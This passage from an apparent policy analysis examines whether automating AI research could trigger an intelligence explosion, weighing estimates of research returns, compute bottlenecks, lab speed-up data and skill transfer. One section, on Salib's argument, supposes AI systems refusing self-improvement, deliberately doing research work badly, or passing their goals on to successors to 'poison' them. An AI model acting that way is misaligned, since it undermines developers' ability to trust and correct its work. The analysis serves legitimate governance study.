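Epoch AI also estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming, and SAT solvers (programs that search for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions). The median estimate was above 1 in all four, but each rests on a single figure for average progress over several years, and none is statistically distinguishable from 1. Some of the estimates also use the wrong kind of efficiency. The size of an automated workforce depends on the compute needed to run AI systems, but the vision data measure the compute needed to train them, and the reinforcement-learning data measure the number of examples they need. Epoch AI gave the chess result more weight.

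For the US economy as a whole, Epoch AI's median estimate was about 0.25. If research across the economy were automated with returns that low, each doubling would take eight times as long as the last. Returns look much higher in software, where even the chess figure implies that each doubling takes only about 15% longer than the last, so a modest error in the data could change a slowdown into an acceleration.

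More recent estimates for AI are higher but no more certain. Chan and colleagues cite central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but only the language model estimate has a 90% interval entirely above 1. These estimates measure research effort by the number of people publishing papers in a field. Language models depend on residual connections, a design that came from computer vision, so a count of language researchers misses some of the work behind them. The true *r* is higher than the estimate if the uncounted effort grew more slowly than the counted effort, and lower if it grew faster.

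Labs were also buying more compute throughout the period. Some methods help mainly at large scale, including the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would not keep finding such gains, so the historical *r* is probably too high for them. On the other hand, most of the estimates ignore post-training, which has also produced large gains.

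Experiments could settle some of this better than more analysis of the same records. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest that labs randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets, then compare the teams' progress. They concede that this would be expensive, and propose a cheaper version that asks managers to estimate how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Testing whether a discovery still works at the largest scale would require a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

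Forethought's median of 1.2 shows how much these numbers depend on judgement. Forethought starts from an estimate of about 1.4 for computer vision. It doubles this to 2.8, because more efficient training also lets labs train more capable automated researchers, and raises it to 4 to allow for post-training. It then cuts the figure to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get ever larger machines to design new algorithms for. Finally, it subtracts 0.5 for the easy discoveries people will already have made by 2030. Each step is reasonable, but without the initial doubling the same steps lead to about 0.6. Forethought puts *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a probability of about 60% that it is above 1.

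Forethought also estimated how much full automation would initially speed up research. It imagined replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies the labour by 900. The estimated speed-up in software progress is only 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, because researchers get in one another's way and compete for compute. The resulting simulations give about a 60% chance that AI makes more than three years of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance that it makes more than ten. They include a ceiling on software quality, and *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches it. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling.

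| Estimate | Subject | Central *r* | Range | Each doubling takes (times the last) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | US economy | 0.25 | | 8 |
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI systems | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 |
| Forethought | AI software after full automation | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 |
| Cited by Chan and colleagues | Three areas of AI research | 1.2–1.9 | 0.38–3.21 | 0.89–0.72 |

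The last column uses the simple formula, with no penalty for duplicated work.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence, and progress accelerated without limit in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that the data are too noisy to treat this figure as a probability. A more informative result is that efficiency had the lower returns of the two quantities in 80% of the simulations. AI seems to be learning new research tasks fast enough to sustain a loop, but it is much less clear that its efficiency is improving fast enough. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten, and knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the loop sustains itself.

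### Experiments need compute

Automated researchers would need chips to test their ideas as well as to think. If a lab had a million automated researchers but no more chips than before, most of them might spend their time waiting to run an experiment.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries. Above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, for instance because researchers with more time to think choose their experiments better. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated this elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

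They got two incompatible answers. The first version measures the raw amount of compute. Its price fell steeply relative to wages, and the labs bought far more of it per employee, as they would if chips could substitute for people. The estimated elasticity is 2.58. The second version measures the number of experiments close in size to the current frontier model. Frontier models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even relative to wages, but the labs kept paying for them instead of making do with more staff, as they would if they needed both experiments and staff. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

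If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion still depends on whether *r* exceeds 1. If it is below 1, the supply of experiments limits progress however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get so much easier to find as software improves that human researchers could set one off by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. More efficient algorithms would not remove this limit, because they reduce the compute each experiment needs but also allow a proportionally larger frontier model.

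Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model.

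Even an elasticity of exactly 1, which lies between the two, could stop the loop. In this case *r* has to be multiplied by labour's share of the research budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. A third of 1.2 to 1.9 is roughly 0.4 to 0.6, well below the threshold. Forethought made a far smaller correction for the same problem, from 4 to 3. AI researchers interviewed for a separate forecast thought that they would be only 40% slower with a tenth of the compute. This supports the smaller correction, because it suggests that compute matters less than its share of the budget implies.

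The strength of the compute objection depends largely on how well small experiments predict large ones. Researchers can already forecast some results from very small training runs, though nobody knows whether this will hold for most discoveries as frontier models grow. Whitfill and Wu note that a constant advantage from working at small scale would not change their conditions. An advantage that grew as AI improved would matter, because the same chips would support a growing number of useful experiments. The objection is therefore weakest if AI systems become better than people at designing and interpreting small experiments.

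### Loops through chips and revenue

Compute can also grow. A 2026 model by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek links software research with hardware research and the wider economy. Davidson also co-wrote both Forethought papers. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, the model uses a table of how strongly progress in each sector speeds up progress in every other. The table's dominant eigenvalue summarizes these effects, and growth accelerates if it is above 1.

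An invented example shows why the links matter. Suppose that a 1% improvement in AI software raises the pace of software progress by 0.8%, and that the same is true of chips. Each sector would then slow down on its own. Now suppose that a 1% improvement in either also raises the pace of the other by 0.3%. A 1% improvement in both then raises the pace of each by 0.8% + 0.3% = 1.1%, which is more than 1%, so the combined system accelerates.

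According to Chan and colleagues, the model implies that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks remained hard to automate. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks those would be. The hardware part of the loop also takes longer because it depends on factories and data centres, as AlphaChip's layouts do. An *r* below 1 for software is therefore reassuring about the next year or two, but less so about the next ten years.

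### Would AI systems cooperate?

All of these models assume that AI systems will do the research that developers give them. Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a capable system might have good reason to refuse. The argument starts from two of the usual reasons for fearing advanced AI: it is hard to give a system the right goals, and a system with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. Both reasons apply equally when an AI builds a more capable AI.

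Salib gives the example of a system whose goal is to make paper clips. The system builds a stronger one and gives it a copy of that goal. If each system's goal counts only the clips it makes itself, the two compete for the same steel, and the original is the weaker one. Salib argues that most of this difficulty remains even when an AI rewrites its own code.

The outcome then depends on the order in which an AI system gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and making sure that a successor shares its goals. Salib thinks that a system of roughly human ability would, like people, recognise the danger well before it could solve the problem. It would therefore prefer to wait, and if the decision were up to the AI systems, progress would level off for a time near human level. Salib also expects that AI systems would find it easier than competing companies to agree to hold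 back.

Salib's argument applies only weakly to the present loop. As long as people choose most of the goals, a model can fix a bug in training code without deciding whether it wants a successor. If a model refused, its developer could retrain it or use another. A model trying to protect its goals might also have better options than refusing, such as doing the work badly or passing its goals on to its successor. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of later ones in this way. If Salib is right about the incentives, automated research might be slower, but its results would also be harder to trust.

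### How far research ability stands apart

Cunningham and colleagues give the clearest formal reason for singling out research ability. One version of their model separates skill at improving algorithms from the skills that the rest of the economy pays for. Only the first affects whether algorithmic progress accelerates there, which supports Good's focus on skill at designing machines.

The separation is less clean in practice, and Cunningham and colleagues call it a strong simplification. They expect an acceleration to extend to other work that computers can check quickly, including much of coding and mathematics. They also describe a financial loop in which a model that translates better, for example, attracts more customers, whose payments fund more chips for training better models. Revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled each year, although investors still provide most of what the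 labs spend. Almost any useful skill therefore contributes something to the next generation of AI, but only after customers have paid, labs have budgeted the money and factories have made the chips, whereas a gain in research ability can speed up the next experiment.

There is also some evidence that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not found a clear benefit from using AI in engineering. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times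 as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point, well below the threshold, and the engineers probably overestimated how much Claude helps them.

The gain per point is probably rising, however. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic's models in November came after this calculation, but it does not show whether *r* exceeds 1, because more automation would speed up research for a while either way. The calculation also relies on a measure of general capability, because no comparable index of research ability exists.

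### If *r* is below 1

If the pessimistic estimates are right and *r* is 0.7, automated research could not keep accelerating by itself, which would weaken the main reason for banning gains in research ability. But progress would still jump at first. If the initial speed-up is eightfold, which is Forethought's median, and software currently doubles every six months, the first doubling after full automation would take about three weeks. Each later doubling would take 1.35 times as long as the one before. Progress would return to its present pace after seven doublings, when software would be 128 times better. On the simple formula, this would take about 15 months, compared with three and a half years at today's pace. Long training runs would probably lengthen this period. A penalty for duplicated work would make the slowdown more gradual, so the fast period would last longer.

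Growth in compute would also speed up software progress, because labs with more chips can run more AI researchers even if their software doesn't improve. In the model, steady growth in compute leads to steady growth in software at *r*/(1 − *r*) times the rate, or about 2.3 times if *r* is 0.7. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. If compute for automated research grew as fast, software would improve about 16-fold a year, compared with roughly threefold on the estimate they use for recent years. The 16-fold figure assumes full automation and no shortage of experiments, so it is closer to an upper bound than a forecast. But an *r* below 1 rules out a runaway loop only while compute is fixed, which strengthens the case for pairing any limit on research ability with one on compute.

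The purpose of a ban would depend on *r*. If *r* is above 1, the purpose is to keep AI below the point where the feedback loop drives progress, and legislators who act late could lose the chance to act. If *r* is below 1, the purpose is to prevent a burst of progress that outruns testing and oversight, and a limit on pace might do that as well as a prohibition. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. Such a rule could allow research ability to keep growing, provided there was time to check each step before the next.

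A fixed limit on research ability would also slow progress, whatever the value of *r*, if it left some essential tasks to people. In Tadepalli's model, people can become the bottleneck even when compute is unlimited. Under the baseline assumptions, a lab whose AI could do half of all research tasks could never do more than about six times as much research as its human staff could alone. If AI could do 80% of the tasks, the maximum would be about 62 times. Because the maximum rises so steeply, a limit would have to apply while people still did a large part of the work.

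Choosing between these rules requires a better estimate of *r* than anyone has, and the labs hold much of the missing information. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how they divide their research spending among staff, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these.

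## Which parts of AI research ability drive the loop?

AI research ability consists of many skills, and current models are much better at some than at others. A limit on this ability would slow self-improvement only if it held back the skills that determine how fast AI improves.

### The work that goes into a new model

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) splits the work of a frontier lab into more than sixty tasks, grouped into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). The ratings are subjective. The list describes how people do research, so it would leave out any route to better AI that looks nothing like human work. For a ban, eight kinds of work matter most.

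The first is choosing research questions, which determines what a lab's staff and chips do for months. People still do nearly all of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used Epoch AI's phases to classify the output of its researchers' coding agents between January and August 2026. Use grew in every category, but high-level planning remained a very small share. The amount of text is a poor measure of influence, since a decision to drop a project may take one sentence, but OpenAI also states that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

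Research taste is the skill of telling which problems are worth solving, which findings are reliable and which approaches will lead nowhere. It determines how much of the other work goes to waste. Anthropic tested this skill in its models using 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude, took a detour. Each model saw the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

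Those moments favoured the models because Anthropic chose ones where the researcher had made a mistake. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Assuming the two sets represent all of a researcher's decisions, a model with those win rates would choose better overall only if more than two-thirds of the decisions were mistakes. Models' research taste is improving, but this test doesn't show that they have caught up with researchers.

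Designing an experiment means turning an idea into a comparison that a training run can settle. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents did this by themselves to study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

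A lab has to write and debug code before it can run any change to the data, the network or the training method. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate at Anthropic reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though a Claude again judged the results. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours. That would normally have taken two or three days. At OpenAI, agents still need steering, and people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

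Making code run faster on chips lets a lab do more training or run more experiments with the same compute. Models are probably strongest at this work, as the 52-fold speed-up on Anthropic's small training script suggests. But some of it has limited room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues note that if a kernel, a small program that runs directly on the chip, is already 50% efficient, its efficiency can at most double.

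Producing training data and tasks gives a model the material it learns from, especially in post-training. Labs already use models to write examples and grade answers. Neither Anthropic's report nor OpenAI's measures how good the results are, so this ability is the hardest of the eight to assess.

Running experiments includes noticing when a training run goes wrong and fixing it before it wastes days of compute. OpenAI reports a notable increase in the use of agents to monitor runs. Attendance at office hours for researchers with broken experiments fell during 2026, and one of the teams running them stopped holding sessions. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although the company's compute had also grown.

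How a lab interprets its results determines which changes go into the next model and what the lab tries next. Anthropic says that models given a published paper's code and data can now reproduce its results almost every time, up from about a fifth of the time in 2024. Knowing what to conclude from a result is much harder than reproducing it, and Anthropic still counts that judgement among its researchers' advantages over models.

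Models do best on work that a computer can check. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. OpenAI similarly says that it now has an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

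### How slow tasks limit fast ones

The gain from speeding up a task depends on how much of the total time it used to take, as with the agent that writes 80% of a lab's code. If tasks that take up a share *p* of the time become *s* times faster and everything else stays the same, the work takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of its former time. The overall speed-up is one divided by that number.

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the tasks that don't get faster limit the overall speed-up. If coding is 40% of research time and becomes ten times faster, research takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of its former time, so it runs about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, the other 60% would remain, so research could run at most about 1.67 times as fast. If tasks making up 95% of the time become ten times faster, research runs about 6.9 times as fast.

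Code review became the new bottleneck at Anthropic when Claude began to write most of the code and people could not review it fast enough. The company now also has a Claude reviewer read every proposed change. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's public website.

The value of a skill therefore depends on what AI has already sped up. Suppose researchers spend 5% of their time choosing questions. Making only this step ten times faster speeds up research by about 5%. But if the other 95% of the work is already ten times faster, the same improvement raises the total speed-up from 6.9 times to 10 times, a gain of 45%. A ban that listed the skills that matter most today could be out of date after a few generations of models.

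The same formula shows how much work a ban would have to keep at human speed. The shares of time in this table are invented.

| Work that stays at human speed | Share of original time | Speed-up if the rest is ten times faster | Speed-up if the rest is instant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing questions and judging ideas | 5% | 6.9 | 20 |
| Those two, plus designing experiments and interpreting results | 20% | 3.6 | 5 |
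| Writing and debugging code | 40% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Any mix that takes up half the time | 50% | 1.8 | 2 |

To limit the total speed-up to twofold, however good AI became at everything else, a ban would have to stop AI from speeding up tasks that originally took half of all research time. Restricting taste alone would be far too little if taste takes up only a few per cent of that time. Coding takes up the largest share, so restricting AI's coding ability would limit the speed-up most. But models already do most of the coding, and coding has more uses outside AI research than the other tasks do.

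Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit inside the training process. Suppose that training has two necessary parts, each using half the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that part's compute tenfold reduces the total to 55% of what it was, and cutting it a hundredfold reduces the total only to 50.5%. Unless AI also began to improve the other part, progress would jump and then stall, a pattern they call a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with new network designs, which take more resources to test.

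### Can many attempts replace taste?

The share of time researchers spend choosing experiments understates the importance of taste, because a badly chosen experiment wastes all the coding, running and analysis that follow. Suppose that one idea in twenty works, and that testing an idea takes ten hours of labour and one day on a block of chips. Each success takes 200 hours of labour and 20 days of chip time. If AI makes the labour ten times faster, a success takes 20 hours of labour but still takes 20 days of chip time. If better taste instead doubles the success rate to one in ten, a success takes 100 hours of labour and 10 days of chip time.

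In this example, faster engineering saves more labour, but only better taste saves chips. The disagreement over taste is therefore partly about compute. A lab with idle chips can make up for poor taste by trying more ideas, but one whose researchers are already queuing for chips has to pick the right experiments to make progress.

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun gives some support to the view that taste is decisive. Contributors try to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made the training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and found that they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work. It then let six AI models continue from the March 2026 record, with a budget of up to $10,000,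 and they made only small contributions.

The AI company Prime Intellect ran a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of time, so making the code faster does not help. Agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps and worked for up to several days. GPT-5.5 reduced this to 3,234, about 8% of the way to the best claimed record of 2,600. Both results are already somewhat dated. METR thought highly of Mythos 5.2 mainly because it performed strongly on a version of the speedrun, so newer models may be much better at finding such improvements.

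Anthropic argues that AI can greatly speed up research without good research taste. It says Claude is already good at the incremental work that accounts for most progress. Setting directions is a single-digit percentage of the work. Even if Claude never learned to do it, people could spend most of their time on it, and each person would steer far more research than before. The bottleneck rule supports this argument but limits the speedup. If people kept 5% of the work, research could run up to 20 times as fast, provided there were enough chips.

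The weak-supervisor project is Anthropic's best example of many attempts replacing research taste, since the agents' 800 hours were probably about ten times what the two researchers spent. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working, 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, so their attempts are not really independent. Repetition also helps only if somebody can tell which attempt worked. The agents had a fixed score to aim at, while a lab choosing a new network design may not know whether it was right until after a frontier training run.

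Anthropic's experience also suggests that taste becomes more valuable as engineering gets easier. Its employees now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so someone has to choose among them.

If being able to make many quick attempts were enough, discoveries should be speeding up wherever computers can check the answer. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for this in public records up to August, treating January 2026 as a possible turning point. Discovery had accelerated sharply for software vulnerabilities and somewhat for mathematical results, but showed no dramatic change for optimisations, the category closest to AI research. Labs have good reason to keep their best optimisations secret, so this is weak evidence about what happens inside them. Still, it suggests that having a quick way to check answers is not enough by itself.

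A ban that reserved only research taste for people would therefore probably fail wherever AI can test ideas reliably and with little compute. It might work for longer on decisions that take a frontier-scale run to check. Even there, Anthropic points out that taste may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire.

### Felt and measured speed-ups

It is hard to establish how much AI already speeds up research. The largest figures come from the labs. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 employees from its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and expects that the true gain in March was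 somewhat below the poll's median estimate.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that the meaning of the fourfold figure is unclear. On a straightforward reading, Anthropic would be as well off without its AI tools if each technical employee did four hours of work for every hour they do now. The author would expect powerful AI much sooner if that were true, and wants better estimates from the labs.

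Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the effect of an eightfold increase in code. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic formula multiplies total output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The bottleneck rule allows less, because it assumes a fixed mix of tasks. If every piece of research needed a set amount of code, even instant coding would free only the half of a researcher's time spent on it, and total code output could at most double. Code output rose eightfold, so either extra code can partly replace other kinds of work, or much of the extra code is worth less than the old code.

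Kwa thinks both may be true. In an earlier METR experiment, developers who could use AI wrote more lines for the same kind of task, with a rough central estimate of 1.83 times as many. Correcting for that, and assuming that AI speeds up low-stakes code the most, lowers the gain per researcher to about 1.8 to 2.1. People also use AI to build things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as an interactive map of a project's dependencies. However, the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than code. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

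Research also needs compute, which coding agents don't supply. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the pace of research is roughly proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, making each researcher 2.8 times as productive would then multiply the pace of research by only about 1.8 (2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77), and doubling the pace would take a gain of about 3.5 times. This fits Anthropic's statement in April that the acceleration from AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling. An eightfold rise in code output is therefore compatible with less than a doubling in the pace of research.

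Experiments have found that AI helps less than people report. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%), but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR (2026) began repeating the experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had been in the first study and 4% less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks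 that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people willing to work without it.

Using a cheaper method, METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its technical staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These estimates cover only tasks that people chose to give to an agent, so they are weak evidence of how much time AI saves over a whole working week.

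Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Value is closer to what matters for the loop, because an agent can quickly finish work that was hardly worth doing. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and most respondents were not at frontier labs. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier gap between impressions and measurements, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR weakly favors the view that this knowledge made their answers more accurate.

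The latest experiment compares two models, which avoids the problem of having participants work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose), and randomly assigned them to Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This comes closer than the other studies to measuring a gain in research ability, because it shows how much more a person can do with a better model. But the study was a pilot with a single, clearly scored task, the kind of work AI does best. By the bottleneck rule, if such work is 40% of research, speeding it up 1.8-fold makes research as a whole only about 1.2 times as fast.

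The best evidence is inside the labs. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to the company's internal information. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Both METR and Anthropic researchers, who had seen that evidence, were still very uncertain how to interpret it. A regulator enforcing a ban on "greatly accelerating" research would have the same difficulty interpreting the data, and would need a legal right to it.

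These studies give different numbers, but most are consistent with AI making researchers at the leading labs around two or three times as productive by mid-2026, and research as a whole less than twice as fast. Newer models have probably raised both figures. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that models' AI research capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The strength of the loop depends on how much faster research gets each time models improve, which METR (2026) calls the most uncertain relationship in the economics of self-improvement.

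### Better researchers and more of them

A lab can also speed up research by running more copies of the model it has, without making any model better at research. Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer hours in total than its people. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human working day, according to OpenAI. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Some of this growth came from better models that people trusted with more work, and some came from running more agents at once.

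If AI already did nearly all the research and a lab ran ten times as many copies of the same model, research would go about four times as fast under Forethought's penalty for duplicated work (λ = 0.6). It would go twice as fast under Forethought's lower value of 0.3, which allows for the other inputs that research needs. A limit on models' research ability would not apply in either case, because no model's ability would have changed.

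Extra copies of a model cannot do a task that is beyond the model, and they compete for the same chips. A model with better research taste gets more out of each experiment, so a gain in ability can be worth more than more copies when compute is scarce.

Some software progress directly increases the number of copies of a model that can run, for example by halving the compute each copy needs. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research into such a method, because it covers improvements that make AI more efficient to use. The Sanders–Casar clause on automating or accelerating research would not cover the method if the model was already below the legal threshold, unless a court counted all the copies as one system.

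Labs would also have a strong incentive to keep using their chips under a limit on ability. When OpenAI imposed new security restrictions on its Astra model in August 2026, the compute allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it tracked fell by 59% in a week. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the fall. If a law barred labs from building better AI researchers, they could similarly use the compute to run more of those still allowed.

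## Do gains in coding and mathematics count as gains in AI research ability?

Coding and mathematics are the hardest skills to classify under a ban on gains in AI research ability, because companies sell both for ordinary purposes, such as maintaining a bank's software or checking an engineer's calculations, and AI researchers rely on both every day. They are also among the areas where general-purpose AI has improved most, according to Bengio and colleagues.

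Part of the reason is that computers can check the results in seconds, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running a program against a set of tests. Reinforcement learning works only if something can tell which of a model's attempts succeeded. Machine learning tasks take much longer to check, because an agent has to train a model before anyone knows whether its idea worked. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have typically allowed an agent up to 24 hours for one such task. Labs therefore have good reason to train on coding and mathematics and hope that the skills carry over. The Information reported that the prospect of automating research is one reason OpenAI has focused so heavily on coding.

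### How each skill could speed up AI research

Gains in coding contribute to AI research more directly than gains in mathematics. Researchers need code for every experiment, for the pipelines that collect and clean training data, and for the kernels that run on the chips. In a video for investors, transcribed by the programmer Willison (2026), Anthropic described how Claude Mythos wrote kernels for the AMD chips the company began using in 2026. Moving to a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months. Mythos got Claude running on the AMD chips in three days with almost no human help, and wrote or converted nearly all the kernels. Anthropic now trains and serves Claude on four families of chips, which helps with the shortage of compute that may limit automated research.

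Better code can also let a lab do more with the same chips. Anthropic calls such a saving a compute multiplier. With a fourfold multiplier, a lab can train a model with 25 units of compute instead of 100. Two separate twofold savings combine into a fourfold saving. Some multipliers come from faster code. Others come from better training methods, and coding skill can be enough to test these methods without being enough to invent them.

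A mathematical theory of why a training method works might suggest a better one, and mathematicians might design better optimisers, but these routes are mostly conjecture. Labs adopt a method because training runs show that it helps, and a theorem about a simplified network may not hold for a real one. Even experiments can mislead in this way. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *MLS-Bench* that methods often help at small scale and then fail at a larger one.

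Training on mathematics might also teach a model to reason carefully in general, which would help with any kind of research. This is easier to test, because researchers can train a model only on mathematics and see what else improves.

### What else improves when a model practises mathematics

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model that had not yet been through post-training, on mathematics alone. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose from 29.7% to 40.6%, and its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 42.6% to 57.7%. But when they trained the same base model to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions to the mathematics problems, its programming score fell to between 22% and 24%. They also tested more than 20 other models that developers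 had tuned for reasoning, and most of those that did well at mathematics had not become better at other things.

The improvement in coding may have little to do with mathematics. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with reinforcement learning on 5,000 mathematics problems. Its score on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, rose from 58.5% to 82.9%. Another copy, trained on 5,000 ordinary chat prompts with a second model scoring the replies for quality, reached 82.3%. A likely explanation is that the base model already knew how to write such functions and almost any sensible reinforcement learning made it do so more reliably.

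Other experiments found much less transfer. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models with the versions their developers had started from. Average accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects the developers had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in other subjects. One coding model gained 30 points at coding and lost 23 on everything else. Training in mathematics tended to improve coding, and vice versa, but neither reliably improved performance in law, finance or medicine.

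*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that training on mathematics barely changed scores in coding and science and made larger models worse at logic puzzles. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics often made models worse at coding. For a model that could already follow instructions, training on coding improved scores on most of the other tests.

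Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, offer a partial explanation. They trained Qwen models on 3,000 examples from each of six subjects. The models improved at mathematics, coding and science, which are common in pre-training text, even when trained on a different subject. At logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting a program's output, the models improved meaningfully only when trained on the same subject.

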